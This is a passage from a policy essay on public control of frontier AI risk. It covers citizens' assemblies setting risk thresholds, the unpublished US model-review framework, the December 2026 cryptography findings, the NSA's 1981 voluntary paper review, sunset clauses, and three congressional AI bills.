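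In California, participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The governor's office said the results would help guide policy. Anyone could take part, so the results reflect the priorities of people who volunteered. None of the three themes includes a level of risk.

Snohomish County's assembly used the better method on a smaller question. Its members worked about 25 hours each, more than 1,000 in total, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Their work shows that residents chosen by lot can agree on detailed advice about AI after three weekends. But deciding how a county office should use a chatbot is much easier than deciding how many harmless models it is acceptable to restrict.

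### Lack of expertise and lack of time

Critics doubt that laypeople can handle a subject this technical. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) replies that participants hear from and question experts, and that randomly selected groups have made good decisions in highly technical areas. It cites processes run by Sciencewise, a publicly funded body in Britain. The Foundation promotes this kind of process, so its claim needs independent support. The Cambridge review board of 1976 provides some, since scientists on both sides of the dispute praised its work.

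Expert disagreement is a harder problem for an assembly than its members' ignorance. Noetel cites skilled forecasters whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 range from 2% to 12%, and an assembly has no good way to decide which of them is right. The hospital question avoids this problem because members decide how many mistakes to accept, whatever the odds turn out to be. Members could also give conditional answers, such as one policy if the risk is 2% and another if it is 12%.

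The public seems to favour experts. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. People may well want scientists to run the tests while still wanting a say in how much danger is acceptable, but the survey's question doesn't separate the two.

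Assemblies are also slow compared with AI development. An open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in five months. Landemore therefore proposes three stages. AI models would first consult huge numbers of people online and produce a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions with each other. Finally, local, national and then global assemblies would revise it over several years.

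The fast stage has serious weaknesses, some of which Landemore acknowledges. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with surveys in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that automated summaries tend to drop uncommon views and exaggerate agreement. If 200 of 10,000 contributors raise a danger to one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may merge their concern into a general category or leave it out. This matters because a threshold needs to protect small groups who face unusual risks.

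A threshold doesn't need the fast stage, because the answer to the hospital question isn't tied to any particular model and could remain valid for several generations of models. Testers would still have to update their methods with every release.

### Framing and corporate cover

The organisers of an assembly can influence its result through their choice of witnesses, options and examples. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* studied this in a citizen jury on AI in energy systems, which used speculative fiction and AI-generated images to help members imagine the technology. It examined both the jurors' conclusions and how the method shaped what they could imagine and decide.

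The hospital question is also biased towards restricting models as the response to danger, when some members might prefer to spend the money on repairing hospital computers. An organiser could let members rewrite the question, and could have supporters and opponents of restriction agree on the witnesses. Holding two assemblies with different organisers would provide a test, since a large gap between their answers would suggest that framing had mattered.

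The problem is worse when the organiser is a company whose products are under discussion. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, published *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* by its founder, Claudia Chwalisz. She finds three faults in the AI companies' experiments with deliberation: the companies choose the agenda, the results don't bind them, and the methods fall short of established standards, for example by excluding people who know nothing about AI. She asks whether such processes can ever be real oversight, or are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

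OpenAI's statement that its results would not be binding supports Landemore's suspicion, as does Anthropic's return to an internal team. Even so, she would use the companies' own chatbots for her first stage, because no government can reach as many people. She wants public authorities to take charge of the later stages, with the United Nations convening the final assembly. This arrangement might work for a broad statement of what people want from AI, but a company should not run any part of a consultation on a threshold that decides whether it may sell its newest model.

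*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes "Democracy Levels", milestones for judging how democratic an organisation's decision-making has become. These can help distinguish consultation from a real transfer of power. On any such scale, a company that promises in advance to follow an assembly's limit, or to publish its reasons for refusing, has given up more power than one that only collects opinions.

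### The claim of elected legislatures

If Congress or a parliament wants to choose the acceptable level of risk, it has a better claim to do so than 100 people picked by lottery, because voters can remove legislators but not assembly members. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, presents deliberation as a complement to representative government. In Paris, according to the Centre, citizens in a permanent assembly draft proposals together with elected legislators. Cambridge's review board only advised, and the city council made the law.

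Companies and the NSA's director currently set the thresholds in use, so an assembly would not be taking this decision away from legislators. It could also make legislating easier. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and a recommendation from ordinary residents might persuade people who would dismiss one from politicians.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that random selection and deliberation are not enough to understand or sustain a healthy democracy, and that lasting publics that shape collective behaviour deserve more attention. An assembly disbands after it reports, whereas a party, union or campaign group can keep up the pressure for years. If an assembly has no such allies, a government can quietly drop the assembly's threshold once a powerful company objects. A law requiring the government to respond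 publicly by a fixed date would make that harder, though legislators would have to care enough to pass it.

### National publics and global risks

An American assembly could accept a risk on behalf of people in Lagos or Manila who had no part in the decision. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) proposes a global assembly to address this, and reports that one was being set up, with climate as its first subject. The practical model is the Conference on the Future of Europe, which included four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens from different countries and a multilingual online platform. Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang cited it in Fortune (2023) when they proposed a global assembly on AI alongside local ones.

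Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, think an assembly could also help rivals slow down together. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Countries and companies likewise need assurance that their rivals will hold back. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators engaged by AI companies can provide that assurance, because these evaluators judge models against limits the companies set. They want an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

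Their argument works only if the US and Chinese governments would prefer a shared slowdown to winning. A government that expects a decisive advantage from being first will not change course because a global assembly disapproves. Landemore compares the authority of a global AI constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments invoke but no court can enforce. It would also be hard to guarantee that assembly members from authoritarian countries could speak freely.

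Efforts to establish public deliberation on AI are still at an early stage. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance, launched a white paper in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies lists more modest designs than a single world assembly, including local dialogues that follow a common format and a body that pays existing assemblies to discuss AI.

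Several countries could put the hospital question to separate assemblies in the same month. Suppose one assembly would accept restricting four harmless models to stop a dangerous one, and another would accept restricting 50. A company that served both countries could apply the stricter limit everywhere or offer the model only where the limit allowed it. If it did the latter, the stricter country would still be exposed to attacks launched elsewhere, so its government would have a reason to negotiate a common limit.

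## How can temporary measures stay accountable and come to an end?

If an assembly or a legislature sets a limit on AI risk, the public needs a way to check that officials apply it. This is currently very hard in the United States because the government keeps its rules for reviewing frontier models secret.

### The unpublished review framework

In early August 2026 the White House went through its finished framework with selected companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said officials did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The White House declined to comment, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Executive Order 14409 classifies the tests of models' hacking skills, which explains some of the secrecy. Officials chose not to publish the rest, which the order does not require them to release.

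On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute to the liberal Center for American Progress and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that the review could let the government deny the public access to a model, that secret rules favoured the largest companies, and that Congress could not write a good law without knowing how the current system worked.

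These groups disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but none can make its case properly without the text. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Adam Thierer of R Street objected to a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants more oversight than Thierer, told reporters that it "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

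Publishing the framework would not be enough, because it covers only models being prepared for release. In an October paper for the Brennan Center, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argued that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. A dispute over cryptography two months later was a good example of the problem he described.

### Cryptography research in December 2026

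Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and proves who sent them. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American AI companies had discovered problems with some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

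Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping people develop new attacks.

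The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so a bank cannot tell which of its systems are at risk. But the bank can still protect itself, because the government and the companies have made the remedy public. They want everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It uses different mathematics that the companies say does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move several years from now but will instead finish it in the first half of 2027.

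It is less clear whether the government tried to stop the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause, partly because China might steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA had disputed reports of such a request. The companies' statement does not mention one.

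The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports giving defenders time before anyone publishes a dangerous finding, but she would not restrict research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves, so slowing legitimate research would not stop an adversary from making the same ones. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

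Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument, since a third could do the same. The best argument for a pause is that spies can't steal an attack nobody has developed. A pause could therefore help if foreign laboratories are well behind and the American companies' security is poor, but outsiders know too little about either condition to judge whether it would.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he did not name. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he praised how officials and companies had handled the encryption problem. If he is right, the White House's assurance in July that it does not approve AI releases was misleading, and the administration has already decided against some developers without outsiders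 being able to examine its decisions.

### The voluntary review of 1981

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a similar dispute between the NSA and university researchers in the 1970s. It began in 1977, when an NSA employee, apparently on his own initiative, warned an engineering society that papers at an upcoming conference might break arms-export law. The conference went ahead. The following year George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, was ordered to keep it secret or face two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, end date or route of appeal. After public protests, officials withdrew it within about two months.

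The American Council on Education then formed a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 it recommended a trial of voluntary review:

1. Authors would send papers to the NSA at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
2. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
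4. Authors and journals could ignore the result.

Davida, a member of the group, was the only one to dissent. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. But in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), Pierce considered the review scheme a failure, citing a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it and reporting that the NSA had threatened to enforce restrictive laws instead. His verdict seems too harsh, since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. In *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the National Research Council found that the NSA had requested only a few changes, with no apparent lasting harm to academic research.

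The scheme probably worked because it required so little. Wallerstein adds that the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other, and that the NSA understood their work. Frontier AI also has few developers, and VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models.

In 1982, the NSA worried most about a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that slipped through review. The 2026 findings may be that kind of breakthrough, but their authors did not want to publish them. A professor who disagreed with the NSA had a career reason to appeal, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI agree with the government about keeping the details secret and have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with it. An appeal process that starts only when an author complains would therefore never start. Someone else, such as an independent reviewer,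 would need to be able to challenge the secrecy.

### Public control over secret decisions

Officials can often publish a limit, such as one on successful attacks on hospitals, while keeping the test secret. Experience with wartime censorship suggests that a clear public rule also makes people more willing to cooperate. Pierce compares several voluntary American schemes, including a largely ineffective one from 1954 that asked businesses not to send unclassified strategic data abroad. Compliance was generally good during the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code listing the types of military information to withhold.

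Someone outside the agency still has to check how officials apply the limit, and that person needs to see the secret evidence. The 1981 study group had no security clearances, and it rejected compulsory review partly because it could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. Cleared reviewers could have judged that, much as METR was able to assess Anthropic's risk report this October. The executive branch appointed all five members of the 1981 appeal committee, so a better panel would include some people chosen by Congress or the courts.

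Giving clearances to a lay panel is harder. Background checks take time and exclude some people, which makes a panel chosen by lot less representative, and members could not tell the public what had persuaded them. It would be simpler to give an ordinary assembly invented cases:

> A company discovers how to read encrypted bank transfers. Replacing the vulnerable systems will take three years. How long may officials keep the method secret, and whom must they tell in the meantime?

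Assembly members could answer this question without learning about any real weakness. Reviewers with security clearance would then check whether officials had followed the assembly's answer in the actual case.

Delayed publication is another compromise. Secrecy protects people only until an adversary makes the same discovery, and the chance of that grows with time. If there is a constant chance each month that an adversary finds the weakness:

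> Chance that an adversary has found it = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^(number of months)

| Months of secrecy | If the monthly chance is 2% | If the monthly chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 26% |
| 12 | 22% | 46% |
| 24 | 38% | 71% |

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But at 5% a month, an adversary would more likely than not have the method after 14 months, while researchers who could help with the defence would still not know about it.

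Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their methods. Waiting until every vulnerable system is gone could take decades. Wallerstein noted that in 1982 the government was still using some encoding equipment from soon after the Second World War. Publication could also let someone who has recorded encrypted messages read them years later. A sensible rule might set a publication date and let officials extend it only if a cleared reviewer accepts their written reasons.

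Because legislators can see material that the public cannot, officials could brief the relevant committees in private on each restriction. They could also publish a yearly count of the models they had reviewed, delayed and rejected, with the average delay. The count would settle whether VandeHei is right about the rejected models, without giving an attacker anything useful. Private briefings alone are weaker, because a legislator who learns of an abuse may be unable to tell anyone.

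### Terms for a temporary restriction

Earlier restrictions differed widely in how they treated the people affected:

| | Secrecy order to Davida, 1978 | Review of cryptography papers, 1981 | Export order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | None | As far as the NSA could give them | None |
| Appeal | None mentioned | Committee of five | Licence application, with a presumption of denial |
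| Planned end | None | Two-year trial | "Until further notice" |
| Outcome | Withdrawn within about two months | Still in effect in 1996 | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The two orders without an end date lasted the shortest time because they caused an immediate public dispute. No one should rely on such disputes as a safeguard, because a restriction that affects a small company or remains secret may not cause one.

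A better order could read like this:

> From 1 March, the developer may offer this model only to vetted security teams. Independent testers found that it can take over a well-defended hospital network without human help, which exceeds the published limit. The order ends on 30 April, or sooner if the developer's filters pass the same test or an equally capable open-weight model becomes available.

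With the written reason, the developer knows what to fix and a court has something to review. Any secret details can go in an annex for the judge and cleared reviewers. In June, by contrast, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could not agree on what the jailbreak had unlocked.

How much notice a developer gets should depend on the danger. The 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had in June might be justified if criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals. Otherwise, a few days would give the developer time to check the evidence and customers time to move to another model. Officials who act without notice could hold the hearing immediately afterwards.

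Appeals need a deadline for a decision, because a developer who wins after six months has still lost most of the model's commercial life. Customers should also be able to appeal. A water company left off the list of vetted defenders may have a better case than the developer, which might prefer to avoid a quarrel with its regulator.

Equal treatment means that the same test result has the same consequence for every developer. Officials could show this by publishing whether each model's result was above or below the limit.

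The conditions for lifting a restriction matter as much as its expiry date. A cybersecurity restriction should normally end once criminals can download an equally capable model. Officials could seek a renewal on the grounds that lifting the restriction would still make attacks a little easier, for instance because the restricted model is faster or cheaper to run, but they should have to prove it. For restrictions on help with biological weapons, a better condition would be that nearly all DNA suppliers screen their orders.

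### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause ends a law or order on a set date unless someone renews it, but officials may renew it every time. The study group's two-year experiment in cryptography was still in effect in 1996, about 15 years after the group proposed it. The extension did little harm because the review was voluntary and mild.

The Patriot Act of 2001 is a more troubling example. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, which had allowed the bulk collection of telephone records, lapsed in 2020. Congress also let its ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004. To end these two measures, opponents in Congress only had to block their renewal, whereas repealing a permanent law would have required a majority in both houses and the president's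 signature.

A measure can also expire when most people want to keep it. The rules in the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 that protect companies when they share information about attacks lapsed at the end of September 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived them six weeks later, but only for a short period. They still had no lasting renewal in June 2026, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, proposed one.

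These few well-known cases aren't a systematic test, but they suggest that an expiry date forces a decision without ensuring a good one. Agencies that use a power every day will ask to keep it, while the people it burdens may be scattered or, if the measure is secret, unaware of it.

Renewal could therefore become harder each time. For example, the Commerce secretary could impose a restriction for 60 days, an independent panel would have to approve the next 60, and anything longer would need approval from a court or a vote in Congress. Each renewal would require new evidence that the restriction was still preventing harm. A restriction on a hacking model would then rarely outlast the defenders' head start, but Congress could keep a restriction on help with dangerous biology for years if it had good reason.

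### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who sets the safety standard | Who tests the models | How the government can block one |
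|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Trahan | No binding federal standard | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Schiff | The regulator, through its evaluations | Independent verification organisations | Refusal of the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Order by the Commerce secretary |

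The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering Toh's concern, because evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. A rule that applied only at release would have missed the cryptography findings, which came from unreleased models. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

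None of the bills clearly defines how much risk is acceptable. The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which six House members from both parties introduced in July, defines a catastrophe much as the state laws do. Auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The June draft defined this as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, so an auditor, rather than an assembly or a legislature, would decide how many lives those benefits were worth. The June draft also excluded risk from lawful federal activity, so it would not have covered the government's own dangerous uses.

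The public has little role in these plans, and Hashim and colleagues mention none in any of the three bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have exempted auditors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. It would also have let the Commerce secretary appoint the head of the new regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Senate confirms all the department's other officials of that rank. Senate confirmation would at least provide a public hearing on who sets the limits.

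Congress could go further without rewriting the bills by requiring the regulator to publish its risk limit, put the value judgements behind that limit to an assembly every few years, and reply to the assembly's recommendations by a fixed date. Many campaigners want the government to have the final say. A second letter published by ARI (2026), sent to the Senate on 16 September, called for the government, rather than companies, to set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits.

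### From practice to statute

None of the three bills is law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority makes that easier for Trahan and Schiff, both Democrats, but their bills will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, has not joined the revised one.

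The quickest way to pass a statute may be to build on what officials already do. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies have already learned to submit models for review, and the government has people who can test them. But Congress would first need to see the secret framework and the record of past decisions, because otherwise it might make a bad practice permanent or remove a part that worked.

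Davida reasonably feared that voluntary review would become compulsory, but a compulsory system can also include protections that OpenAI lacked in June, such as a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. Similarly, in 1984 Pierce wanted Congress to replace legally doubtful export rules on cryptography with a limited system of review that complied with the First Amendment.

Companies will try to influence the details. Anthropic has asked for a statutory power to block dangerous models, and a draft bill it had circulated to legislators leaked in October. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

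Interim measures would still be needed for a time after a law passes. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight developers keep matching the best hacking models in about five months, they could do so three times in that period. Congress could cover the gap by continuing the present reviews under published rules, with a right of appeal, and having them expire the day the permanent system begins. Britain's voluntary licensing of embryo research ended similarly, when a statutory authority took over.
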